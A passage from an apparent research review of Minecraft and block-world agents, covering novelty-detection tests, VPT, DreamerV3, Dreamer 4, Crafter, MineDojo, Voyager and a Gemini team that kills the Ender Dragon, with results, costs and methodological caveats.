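| Interaction | Objects bounce with different energy | A tree grown from a sapling leaves a new sapling when cut |
| Behaviour of objects or actors | Blocks attract the pole | Traders supply the pogo stick |
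| Global rule | Different gravity | The whole map is shifted |
| Process nobody controls | None | Wind moves the player |

CartPole++ supports four of these six types of change and POGO supports all six, but changes are not always easier to detect in the simpler world. PAL's text descriptions label each object with its type, so a HYDRA agent can find a thief by checking the label against a list. In CartPole++, the agent has to work out from the cart's movement that it has become heavier.

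HYDRA does this by planning with an explicit model of the physics. It predicts where the cart and pole will go, compares this with where they went, and flags a possible novelty if the gap exceeds a threshold. It then searches for a repair by raising or lowering numbers in the model, such as the cart's mass, by fixed amounts. For each candidate, it simulates the same pushes again and checks how well the prediction matches the observed motion. In an example from Mohan and colleagues, the best repair is to add 0.2 to one number three times. The search favors repairs with few changes, and a faster version alters only one number at a time, on the assumption that each novelty has a single cause.

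Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues found in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (2023) that this approach handles some novelties very quickly. People can also understand the repair, since it shows which quantity changed. But the approach works only if the model already includes that quantity. HYDRA can correct its value for gravity, for example, but it couldn't discover wind unless its designers had included a variable for it.

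Washington State University made a version of VizDoom for the same kind of test. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) adapted it so that every game had four each of enemies, health packs, ammunition and traps. Before any change, a trained agent won 991 of 1,000 games. With so high a win rate over that many games, even a drop of two or three percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. But the agent had almost no room to improve, so the test could hardly show whether it could exploit a helpful change.

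Even with a shared procedure, scores from different worlds may not be comparable, because a change in one world may be much harder to notice than a change in another. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) notes that some changes are impossible to detect, for example when an altered object looks normal and is out of reach. It proposes measuring the difficulty of each change separately, so that evaluators don't blame the agent for missing an undetectable one.

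### Detecting changes in images with NovelCraft

Text descriptions make new objects easy to spot, so researchers also tested whether new objects could be detected from screen images. *NovelCraft* (2022) is a dataset of images and matching text descriptions, recorded while an agent worked on the POGO task. It covers more than 50 classes of scene, most of which include an added object such as a jukebox or a block of TNT. The new object is often far away or partly hidden.

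Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues used NovelCraft to train their image detector, an autoencoder network that compresses small patches of an image and then redraws them. Because they trained it only on normal scenes, it redraws unfamiliar objects badly. The detector reports a novelty if its largest error in an episode exceeds a threshold.

The detector raised a false alarm in 69 per cent of normal cases in NovelCraft when its threshold was low enough to catch 95 per cent of novelties. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 19 per cent but caught only 67 per cent of novelties. Even rare false alarms matter in a tournament, because a single one before the change spoils the trial. A detector with a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm in each game has a 22 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹²) of raising at least one in 12 normal games.

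### Changes the designers thought of

All these tests are limited to changes that evaluators have thought of, unlike changes in the real world. Developers who know the list can also prepare their agents for it. The agent of Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues shows signs of such preparation. For example, when an action fails, one of its strategies is to try again while holding an unfamiliar object, because what the player is holding often matters in Polycraft.

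The developers knew 216 of the 288 changes in advance. A separate team concealed the other 72 and ran the tests, so the developers couldn't have tuned their agents to those changes. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in Monopoly, where an independent evaluator compared teams' agents on nine sets of changes. One agent won 76 per cent of its games under normal rules, and between 29 and 94 per cent after the changes.

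The clearest evidence from PAL comes from the image detector, which caught 85 per cent of concealed novelties with the stricter threshold, compared with 67 per cent in NovelCraft, but false alarms rose from 19 to 30 per cent. The concealed novelties were probably easier to see, so the higher detection rate doesn't show that the detector worked better on unfamiliar changes. The full agent's overall results average known and concealed changes, so they can't show how much it benefited from its developers' knowledge.

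Keeping some changes secret only partly addresses the objection, because the concealed changes came from the same ten categories as the known ones. They tested whether an agent could handle new examples of familiar kinds of change. This is still a much harder test of adaptation than a new map. An agent that passes has shown that it can revise what it knows about the rules, at least within those categories.

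The tests also provide little evidence of whether agents get better at adapting. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, by Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, describes the ideal as an agent that improves at handling change by experiencing it, as an immune system does with infections. Measuring this would require a series of different changes and a comparison agent that experiences only the last one. Each PAL tournament had one change and never returned to the normal rules, so it couldn't show whether an agent had forgotten how to play by them. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) continues research on adapting to novelty with a newer kind of agent, one that works in a computer terminal.

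## Agents that reach diamonds from pixels, and what their training costs

The POGO agents read the state of the game as text, so they never had to spot a tree on the screen or aim at it. Between 2022 and 2025, three projects trained agents that found diamonds using the screen image. Video PreTraining (VPT) started from online videos, DreamerV3 learned from its own play, and Dreamer 4 learned from recordings without playing the game. The three projects followed different rules, and their training costs differed widely.

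### VPT: imitating online videos

People have uploaded hundreds of thousands of hours of Minecraft videos, but a video doesn't show which keys the player pressed. An agent that learns by imitation needs both the screen and the action. Baker and colleagues, at OpenAI, filled in the missing actions:

1. They paid people to play while a program recorded the screen, keys and mouse. On 1,962 hours of these recordings, they trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers each action from the surrounding video.
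2. They found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos online. A filter removed segments with logos, webcam pictures or other game modes, which left about 70,000 hours.
3. The inverse dynamics model labelled every frame of those 70,000 hours with its best guess at the action.
4. A second network, the foundation model, learned to imitate the labelled players by behavioural cloning.
5. The researchers trained this network further on about 3,000 hours of video from the first minutes of new worlds.
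6. Finally, the agent played the game itself and improved through reinforcement learning.

In step 4, training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t), \quad \text{where } a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T)$$

Here $o_t$ is the image at time $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the imitating network and $p_{\text{IDM}}$ is the inverse dynamics model. A frame adds 0.11 to the total if the network gives the labelled action a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1.

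The labelling model is given the whole clip, up to frame $T$, so it can use what happens after frame $t$. If a log breaks two frames later, the player must have been holding the attack button. The imitating network is given only the frames up to $t$, so it has to infer what the player intends. Labelling is therefore much easier to learn, and the labelling model got 90.6 per cent of key presses right on recordings not used in training. Baker and colleagues estimated that 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been enough to train it.

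The largest foundation model had half a billion weights and took nine days to train on 720 V100 graphics processors (GPUs). It could chop trees and swim, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

Reinforcement learning took the agent much further. It had ten minutes to get a diamond pickaxe and earned rewards for the items needed along the way. These rewards could mislead it. The quickest way to get stone is to dig straight down with the wooden pickaxe, but the agent then leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe. The agent played about 1.4 million episodes, or 27 years of game time. The table compares it with people who had the same goal but a limit of 20 minutes.

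| Item | Agent's episodes | Human players' episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent matched or beat the humans up to the point of obtaining diamonds, but it rarely crafted a diamond pickaxe. It used the ordinary keyboard and mouse controls, including dragging ingredients around the crafting grid, and its only input was a 128-by-128-pixel image.

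Baker and colleagues also varied the starting point for reinforcement learning:

| Starting point | How far the agent got |
|---|---|
| Random weights | A few sticks, and never logs reliably |
| Foundation model | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Foundation model, then early-game videos | Diamond pickaxe |
| The same, without a penalty for changing old behaviour | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

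The last row is a case of catastrophic forgetting within a single long task. The foundation model had watched people smelt iron, so it probably had some ability to do so. But the agent earned nothing for that ability until it had stone, ore and a furnace. While it practised chopping trees for reward, training overwrote the skills it would need later. The remedy was to add a penalty:

$$L = \rho\, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{pt}}, \pi_\theta)$$

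The KL term measures how far the agent's current policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the frozen pretrained policy $\pi_{\text{pt}}$, much like the penalty in CLEAR. Its strength $\rho$ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05 per cent after each round of training, to about 0.03 after 4,000 rounds. This schedule let the agent keep its old skills while it needed them and change more freely later.

Every VPT result comes from one training run, so small differences in success rates could be due to chance, but the gaps between the four starting points are too large for that.

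### DreamerV3: learning a model of the game

DreamerV3 used no human recordings. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe an agent built around a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays the game and stores the images, actions and rewards.
2. The world model trains on this stored experience. It compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue.
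3. Starting from stored moments, the world model generates short sequences of what might happen next, without running the game. One network, the actor, chooses the actions in these sequences, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow.
4. The actor learns to favour actions that lead to higher predicted reward, then returns to the game to collect more experience.

The core of the world model is

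$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

where $z$ is the code for an image, $a$ is an action and $h$ is a running memory of what has happened so far. During step 3 there is no new image to encode, so the predicted code $\hat{z}_t$ takes its place. The model also learns to redraw each image from its code, which keeps the code from leaving out much of what was on screen. In tests on 14 tasks, Dreamer's performance depended mostly on this redrawing and much less on predicting rewards.

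A predicted sequence covers 16 steps, less than a second of Minecraft. The critic has to account for everything after that, so the actor learns from a mixture of predicted rewards and the critic's estimates:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, $c_t$ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sources. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away (50 seconds of play) counts for 5 per cent of its value. A diamond twenty minutes away has practically no effect on how the agent chops its first tree. DreamerV3 therefore relied on earning one point for each of the twelve items in the chain.

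### One set of settings

Researchers usually have to adjust an algorithm's settings for each new kind of task, partly because rewards differ so much in size. Hafner and colleagues reduced this problem by having the networks predict a compressed version of large numbers:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9, so rewards in the thousands don't cause updates a thousand times larger than rewards of 1 do. With this and similar techniques, DreamerV3 could use nearly the same settings for more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including 57 Atari games, 30 DeepMind Lab levels and simulated robots. On DeepMind Lab, it did better after 100 million frames than IMPALA did after a billion steps.

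Some settings did vary between groups of tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the earlier version of the paper, lists how often the agent trained on each stored step, which ranged from 32 to 1,024 times depending on the group. The agent also used a smaller network for the simulated robots. Still, Hafner and colleagues did no tuning for Minecraft, where each attempt would have taken more than a week.

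Ten Minecraft agents trained with the same algorithm each played for 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours, and all of them found at least one diamond. Agents trained with three other algorithms, including IMPALA and Rainbow, got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond.

Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond during training, which shows that DreamerV3 can discover the whole chain by itself but not that it can get diamonds reliably. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports a success rate of 0.4 per cent per episode at the end of training. Episodes last up to 30 minutes, so this is an average of one diamond in up to 125 hours of play, whereas an experienced human needs about 20 minutes. Even at that rate, an agent would be almost certain to find at least one diamond over 100 million steps, because they contain at least 2,777 episodes.

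### How DreamerV3's game differed from MineRL's

DreamerV3 played a modified version of MineRL's ObtainDiamond task. The differences from the 2021 contest's research track affect both the difficulty and the score.

| | MineRL research track, 2021 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the game | 8 million frames | 100 million steps |
| Human recordings | Allowed | None |
| Actions and inventory | Disguised as lists of numbers | Readable |
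| Breaking blocks | Normal speed | Faster |
| Jumping | Agent has to hold the key | Environment holds the key for 0.2 seconds |
| Episode limit | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Reward per item | 1 to 1,024 points | 1 point |

Faster block breaking matters most, because at normal speed random exploration almost never produces the long run of attacks needed to break a single block. The need to hold down a button is one of the main reasons learning from scratch fails under the normal rules, as VPT's agent with random weights showed, though Hafner and colleagues reasonably argue that it isn't one of the game's essential challenges. DreamerV3 could also craft an item with one command, as the contest entries could.

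In the original environment, an episode ended as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, sometimes before the diamond reached its inventory, so a successful agent could miss the final reward. The DreamerV3 experiments fixed this by continuing each episode until the agent died or ran out of time.

Because of these changes, DreamerV3's average of 9.1 points can't be compared directly with the MineRL scores. WinOrGoHome had found diamonds more reliably, in 21 of 100 episodes in the introductory track, but with hand-picked actions and 25 times as much training. DreamerV3's advance was to find diamonds without human recordings, hand-written behaviour or a curriculum designed for the game.

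### Dreamer 4: training without live play

A robot that learns by trial and error can break things, so many researchers want agents that learn from existing recordings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* tested this idea on the diamond task. Its agent, Dreamer 4, trained only on 2,541 hours of gameplay recorded by OpenAI's paid players and did not play the real game until its final test.

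The world model is much larger than DreamerV3's, with two billion weights instead of 200 million. It learns by repairing damaged video frames:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau x_1$$

Here $x_1$ is a real frame in compressed form, $x_0$ is random noise and $\tau$ sets how much of each is in the mixture. At $\tau = 0.1$, the frame is nine-tenths noise. The network takes the earlier frames and the player's actions as input and predicts the clean frame. To generate new video, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in four passes.

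The researchers then extended the network to imitate the players on twenty small tasks, such as mining a log or placing a furnace, and to predict when a player would complete each one. Finally, the agent practised these tasks inside the world model, using the predicted completions as its reward. A penalty kept it close to the imitated behaviour.

They tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes in random worlds. The table gives success rates in per cent.

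| Item | VPT without reinforcement learning | Imitation only | Imitation, told the current task | World model, then imitation, told the current task | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 71.4 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 8.8 | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

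Practice inside the world model made little difference to the early items but raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent. It also produced the only diamonds, but there were just seven, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.4 per cent.

Much of the improvement over VPT came from telling the agent what to do next. During the test, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of 25 instructions, from "mine 10 logs" to "mine a diamond". This help raised the success rate for stone pickaxes from 8.8 to 53.8 per cent (third and fourth columns). DreamerV3 had to discover the order of the steps, whereas Dreamer 4 was trained and tested with the steps already laid out.

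The list also has the agent make a new crafting table before each pickaxe, so it doesn't have to find the old one. This helps because the agent's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds. When people tried to play inside the world model, they completed 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

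The comparison between Dreamer 4 and VPT needs two corrections. First, the VPT agent in the table had not practised in the live game. The version that had done so found diamonds in almost 20 per cent of ten-minute episodes, far more often than Dreamer 4 did in an hour. Second, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* says that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data, but that figure counts all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found. Only 70,000 hours were kept for training after filtering, so the ratio is closer to 28.

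### Work since Dreamer 4

*ARM-FM* (October 2025) shows how much intermediate rewards matter in a version of the diamond task set in Craftium, a block world that runs faster than Minecraft. With a reward only for the diamond, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, made almost no progress. It consistently learned the full sequence from wood to diamond once a language model divided the task into stages and the agent earned a reward for each.

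In August 2026 *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) returned to rules close to those of the original contest, with small images and a 15-minute limit. Its controller, a network with 200 million weights, combines a world model with imitation of recorded segments paired with instructions. The test covers 500 episodes, five times as many as in WinOrGoHome's score, in worlds the agent has not seen. Even so, an agent with DreamerV3's success rate would have a 13 per cent chance of finding no diamonds.

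### New worlds, new domains and new tasks

Three claims about generality are easy to confuse. An agent may succeed in a world it has never seen, a training method may work in many domains, or an agent may use what it learned in one task to do better at another, which is what lifelong learning requires.

| | Success on new world seeds | One method in many domains | Skills carried from task to task |
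|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | Yes | Tested only in Minecraft | Partial evidence, from videos to live play |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | Yes, on over 150 tasks | Not tested |
| Dreamer 4 | Yes | Agent tested only in Minecraft | Partial evidence, for predicting video |

DreamerV3 provides the best evidence for the second claim, but press coverage confused that claim with the third. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* reported that DreamerV3's creators saw it as a step towards machines that apply knowledge from one domain to new situations. DreamerV3 used the same algorithm and settings for Atari and Minecraft, but each agent started with new weights, so nothing one agent learned in Pong could help another in Minecraft.

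VPT comes closer to showing transfer, because a pretrained agent succeeded where one with random weights failed. But the videos used for pretraining showed people playing the same game and often doing the same things, such as smelting iron. The experiment therefore shows that watching a task helps an agent learn it, not that one skill helps with a different one. Baker and colleagues also didn't retest the agent on its other skills, such as hunting or building, after it had specialised in diamonds.

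Dreamer 4 learned its twenty tasks together, which is multi-task learning. The more interesting evidence is of transfer, from a controlled experiment on its world model. The researchers trained the model on video from all three of the game's dimensions but gave it the players' actions only for the ordinary surface world. They then tested how well it predicted the effects of actions in the Nether and the End, which look completely different. By one measure of image accuracy, it got 76 per cent of the benefit of having the actions for every dimension. What it had learned about the controls carried over, although the experiment tested video prediction rather than task performance.

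### Cost as a limit on evaluation

| Training stage | Hardware | Days | Processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, labelling model | 32 A100 GPUs | 4 | 128 |
| VPT, largest foundation model | 720 V100 GPUs | 9 | 6,480 |
| VPT, reinforcement learning | 80 GPUs | 6 | 480 |
| | 56,719 CPUs, mostly running the game | 6 | 340,000 |
| DreamerV3, one agent | 1 A100 GPU, plus CPUs for 64 copies of the game | 8.9 | 8.9 (GPU only) |

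Dreamer 4's models trained on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated to include Dreamer 4, notes that the larger world model is also slower to generate experience. It produces 21 frames per second on one H100 GPU, barely faster than the game's normal speed.

Hafner and colleagues contrast their single GPU with VPT's 720, each running for nine days. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the diamond-finding VPT agent started from a foundation model half the size of the largest one and trained with half as many passes through the data. VPT also had to learn the ordinary controls, and it found diamonds far more often.

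Experiments are harder to check when training is expensive. Baker and colleagues found late in their work that they had removed too many idle frames from their training data, and they could not afford to repeat all their experiments with fewer removed. DreamerV3 was cheap enough to train ten times, which makes the claim that every agent found a diamond somewhat more credible.

A proper test of transfer would multiply the compute needed, even with DreamerV3. Suppose a researcher trains an agent on five Minecraft tasks in a row, with 100 million steps for each. Measuring forward transfer also requires training a new agent from scratch on each of the last four tasks, for a total of nine training periods. Ten repetitions would take about 800 GPU-days.

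When success is rare, testing also takes many episodes. Suppose one agent finds diamonds in 0.4 per cent of episodes and another in 0.8 per cent. A researcher would need about 5,900 episodes from each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At 30 minutes per episode, that is over 200 million steps per agent, more than twice as many as DreamerV3 took to train. Comparing success rates for earlier items, such as the iron pickaxe, takes far fewer episodes.

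### Crafter and Craftax

One response to these costs is to keep Minecraft's structure and simplify everything else. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with generated worlds. An agent's score depends on how often it unlocks each of 22 achievements. *AgentKit* (2024) describes these as seven levels of a technology tree, so later achievements depend on earlier ones, as in Minecraft. The agent sees an area of seven by nine squares from above and chooses among 17 actions.

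Crafter's developer aimed for tasks that were "challenging yet not hopeless" for the methods of 2021, which avoids the floor effect of the diamond task. Crafter is small enough for systematic experiments. Hafner and colleagues used it, along with a DeepMind Lab level, to compare six sizes of DreamerV3, from 12 million to 400 million weights. Larger networks scored higher and needed less experience. In Minecraft, each run of the same comparison would have taken a week or more.

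*Craftax* (2024) introduced a game built for speed, with more complex rules. It reported that existing reinforcement learning algorithms could not solve the game, and proposed it for studying exploration, long-term reasoning and continual learning. Because researchers can run long experiments and repeat them, a failure in Craftax is more informative than one in Minecraft.

Both games are two-dimensional, so the agent doesn't have to aim, turn its head or work out that a tree is hiding a cave. It also can't dig down to the diamonds and get lost on the way back. It still sees only part of the map, so it needs some memory, but the view from above makes routes much easier to recognise. The controls are simpler too. VPT's agent chose among 8,461 key combinations and 121 mouse movements at every step, while Crafter's agent has 17 actions.

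There is also much less human play to learn from. *MineDojo* lists 100 recorded expert episodes for Crafter, far too few to replace the videos that VPT used. Crafter and Craftax are therefore useful for testing whether an agent can keep and combine skills, but they provide little evidence about whether it can learn those skills from first-person images or by watching people.

### MineStudio and the work around the experiment

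Training these agents takes engineering and testing as well as computing time. Before they could train anything, Baker and colleagues had to build a recorder for their paid players and a version of the game that kept its display and its world in step. Hafner and colleagues had to play MineRL themselves to find its faults, including the one that cut episodes short at the diamond. A team that misses such a fault may blame its algorithm for a low score.

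Cai and colleagues built MineStudio so that researchers don't have to repeat this work. The software package has seven parts: a simulator, tools for managing recorded play, model templates, standard tests, and code for training agents from recordings, training them in the game, and running them once trained. Researchers can change one part, such as the reward, without rebuilding the others.

*MCU* (2023), a set of tests for Minecraft agents, uses MineStudio's ready-made components to set up the world, summon creatures and reset quickly between attempts. Another component records every agent's play in the same format, so one program can score agents with different internal designs. This makes it easier to compare agents under the same conditions, which VPT, DreamerV3 and the MineRL entries did not share. MineStudio saves programming time, but a training run of 100 million steps still requires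 the agent to play all of them.

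## Language-model agents and the defeat of the Ender Dragon, 2022 to 2026

VPT and the Dreamer agents needed days of training on Minecraft video or play. A large language model can supply a good deal of information about the game before it starts playing, because its training text includes recipes, guides and players' discussions. From 2023, researchers used this information by having models write short programs that control a player. In 2026, agents of this kind killed the Ender Dragon.

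### MineDojo's tasks and library

*MineDojo* argued in 2022 that learning everything by trial and error would be extremely inefficient in a world as complex as Minecraft, and that agents should learn from the internet, as people do. The project collected wiki pages, 340,000 Reddit posts, and 33 years' worth of narrated YouTube videos, whose transcripts contain 2.2 billion words.

The project also defined over 3,000 tasks, about half of which a program can score. Each of these 1,581 tasks has a goal in English, starting conditions and a success function:

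$$f_S(s_t) \in \{0, 1\}$$

The function takes the game state $s_t$ and returns 1 if the agent has met the goal. The tasks involve surviving for a number of days, harvesting materials, making tools or fighting monsters. They were generated from templates by varying details such as the terrain, the starting inventory and the quantity required, so there are far fewer distinct challenges than tasks.

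The other 1,560 tasks are creative ones, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside. The researchers wrote 216 of them, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated 302 with the language model GPT-3. No simple function can recognise a haunted house, so the researchers trained a network called MineCLIP to score how well 16 frames of video match a sentence. They also used this score as a reward for training agents. An agent learning to shear a sheep, for example, gets a higher reward when the screen looks like the videos in which players talk about shearing sheep. Agents trained this way solved most of the 12 tasks in the experiments.

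Those experiments used none of the wiki pages or Reddit posts. Language models would later make much more use of such text.

MineDojo's simulator included the Nether and the End, which MineRL did not support natively. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) recall in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that one of MineDojo's "moonshot" goals was to kill the Ender Dragon, starting with nothing in a new world. Three years later, after DreamerV3 found diamonds, Jeff Clune, who had worked on VPT, told Scientific American that the dragon was an even bigger target.

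### Voyager: a library of programs

Guanzhi Wang, Yuqi Xie and colleagues presented Voyager in 2023. It uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for controlling Minecraft players. Voyager chooses its own tasks and repeats the following steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the player's inventory, health and surroundings, along with lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. It proposes a next task, with the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible.
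2. The system searches a library of earlier programs and retrieves the five whose descriptions fit the task best.
3. GPT-4 writes a new program, using the retrieved ones as examples. It can also call a few functions that the researchers wrote, such as one for mining a block and one for crafting an item.
4. The game runs the program and returns any errors, along with messages such as how many iron ingots are missing.
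5. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the player has completed the task and, if not, suggests what to change. The first copy then revises the program. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.
6. If the program works, Voyager adds it to the library with a short description.

GPT-4's weights stay the same throughout, so everything Voyager learns is in the library and the lists of tasks. Learning a later task can't overwrite a stored program, which protects old skills much as frozen columns do in a progressive network. Voyager still can't use an old skill if the search in step 2 doesn't find it.

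Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for 160 rounds of prompting each. It obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best of the other language-model systems they adapted to the game. On average, it made wooden tools after 6 rounds, stone tools after 11 and iron tools after 21. It made diamond tools in only one run, after 102 rounds.

The researchers then removed or replaced one part of Voyager at a time. When tasks came in random order, it found 93 per cent fewer items, because it often attempted tasks it lacked the materials for. Removing the check in step 5 reduced the number of items by 73 per cent. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when the older GPT-3.5 did. Without the library, it kept pace with the full version at first but later stopped making progress.

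The researchers also tested whether the library helped in a newly generated world. They emptied the player's inventory and set four tasks that Voyager had not been given before. Each system had three attempts at each task, with up to 50 rounds per attempt. They tried AutoGPT, a general-purpose language-model agent, both with and without Voyager's library. The table shows the average number of rounds in successful attempts, with the number of successes in brackets.

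| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) |
| Bucket of lava | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | Never (0 of 3) |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |

This experiment is closer to a test of transfer than most in Minecraft, because Voyager kept only its stored programs in the new world and was compared with a version that lacked them. The programs reduced the number of rounds Voyager needed by between 22 and 47 per cent. But the version without them still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, so GPT-4 could usually work out these tasks on its own. The programs made a larger difference to AutoGPT, which failed every attempt without them and succeeded in four with them. Three attempts per task are too few to measure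 any of these effects precisely.

### Four Gemini agents and one goal

Faldor and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, put four agents in a newly generated survival world and told them to kill the Ender Dragon. Each was a copy of the same general-purpose coding agent, running on the language model Gemini 4 Argon. Like Voyager, they played through Mineflayer, but they had only the standard library and its pathfinding plugin, with no game functions written by the researchers.

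An agent would write a JavaScript program, for example to walk somewhere and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. Once the program finished or ran out of time, the agent read the resulting text and wrote the next program. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. The agents could talk through the game's chat and keep notes in a shared memory. Their instructions described the goal in one paragraph and gave general advice to build reusable tools, check results and write down lessons, but included no strategy. A fifth agent watched for cheating and never played.

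The game ran on Easy difficulty, with cheat commands turned off and no human help. The team ran 2,783 programs and died 605 times before winning after 27 hours 14 minutes.

| Time into the run | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | One agent proposes a division of labour |
| 1 h 42 min | The team lights a portal to the Nether, and has iron tools and diamonds within two hours |
| About 5 h 30 min | The team has 15 ender pearls in a shared chest |
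| 10 h 46 min | One agent calculates where the stronghold is |
| 13 h 17 min | The portal to the End opens |
| About 21 h | One agent explains why the dragon keeps recovering |
| 27 h 14 min | The dragon dies |

Endermen teleport towards a player who looks at them, but they are almost three blocks tall. Three of the agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, so the endermen they attracted couldn't get in.

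To find the stronghold, an agent called janesick threw two eyes of ender from different places. Each eye flies towards the stronghold, so the two flight paths should cross near it:

$$P_1 + t_1 u_1 = P_2 + t_2 u_2$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the starting points, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the directions of flight, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the unknown distances to the crossing. One eye started at (17.5, −164.5) on the map and flew in direction (0.324, −0.946). The lines crossed about 1,280 blocks along its path, at (432, −1376). The portal room was at (463, −1406), only 43 blocks from the crossing.

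Carrying items safely was harder. The team took more than six hours to bring blaze powder back from the Nether, partly because one agent, janesick, burned to death while carrying twelve units of it. Later, another agent drowned while carrying all twelve eyes of ender. Dropped items disappear after a few minutes, so its teammate bulicame received the exact location and the deadline, and collected the eyes with two and a half minutes left.

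The fight in the End took nearly 14 hours, about half the run, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. Ten crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon. About 21 hours into the run, the agent auratian pointed this out and found a way to reach the crystals without a pickaxe by piling up dirt beside each pillar. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and forty minutes and killed the dragon 39 minutes after that.

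The four players processed about 1.35 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and generated another 16 million. This would cost about $520 at Gemini's introductory list price, or $1,040 at the standard price, not counting the cost of training the model. Playing was cheap compared with training VPT or DreamerV3. Ten runs of the same length would cost about $5,200 at the introductory price, so the model's price is not much of an obstacle to repeating the experiment.

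### Learning during the run

The agents accumulated notes and programs as they played, though their weights did not change. Nineteen minutes into the run, an agent called gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with this workaround appears in 655 programs, almost a quarter of the total, and all four agents used it. More than half of the programs refer to another helper, which stops code left running by a program that has run out of time. The agents kept 42 helper functions available between programs, including one that keeps a player afloat in water.

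They also made rules from their failures. After a fireball from a flying monster called a ghast destroyed some dropped items, auratian posted a rule for avoiding such losses, and two minutes later janesick explained the cause and suggested a fix.

This is good evidence that the agents kept what they had learned and reused it for more than a day. One agent's discovery also reached the other three, which would be much harder if each agent's skills were stored in the weights of its own network. The evidence that reuse improved their play is weaker. A count of programs containing a function doesn't show how many would have failed without it, and the instructions had told the agents to build such tools. A falling error rate would be more convincing, but Faldor and colleagues give only the rate for the whole run, in which 22 per cent of programs ended in an error.

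During their first hours in the End, the agents also noted that they should not wait on the arrival platform and should approach the dragon only while it was perched. These rules were useful but did not address the main problem, which was that the agents could not win the fight while the crystals were intact.

The run had no second stage to test how much the notes helped. Voyager's developers moved its library to a new world, whereas the Gemini agents stayed in one. Faldor and colleagues could compare a new team given the notes with one that starts without them, though much of the shared memory consists of coordinates that would be useless in a different world.

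### What the agents were given

Faldor and colleagues discuss several limits of their result, the most important being that the agents had information a human player would not. Mineflayer lists nearby blocks exactly, including those hidden behind solid rock, so an agent can look up the position of diamond ore that a human would have to dig for. It also reports the dragon's internal state, which the agents used to study the dragon's behaviour. Another limit is that the route-finding plugin handles much of the walking.

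On Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. The model also knew a lot about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training text. Faldor and colleagues say the run tested whether an agent could turn this knowledge into working programs and teamwork, not whether it could play an unfamiliar game.

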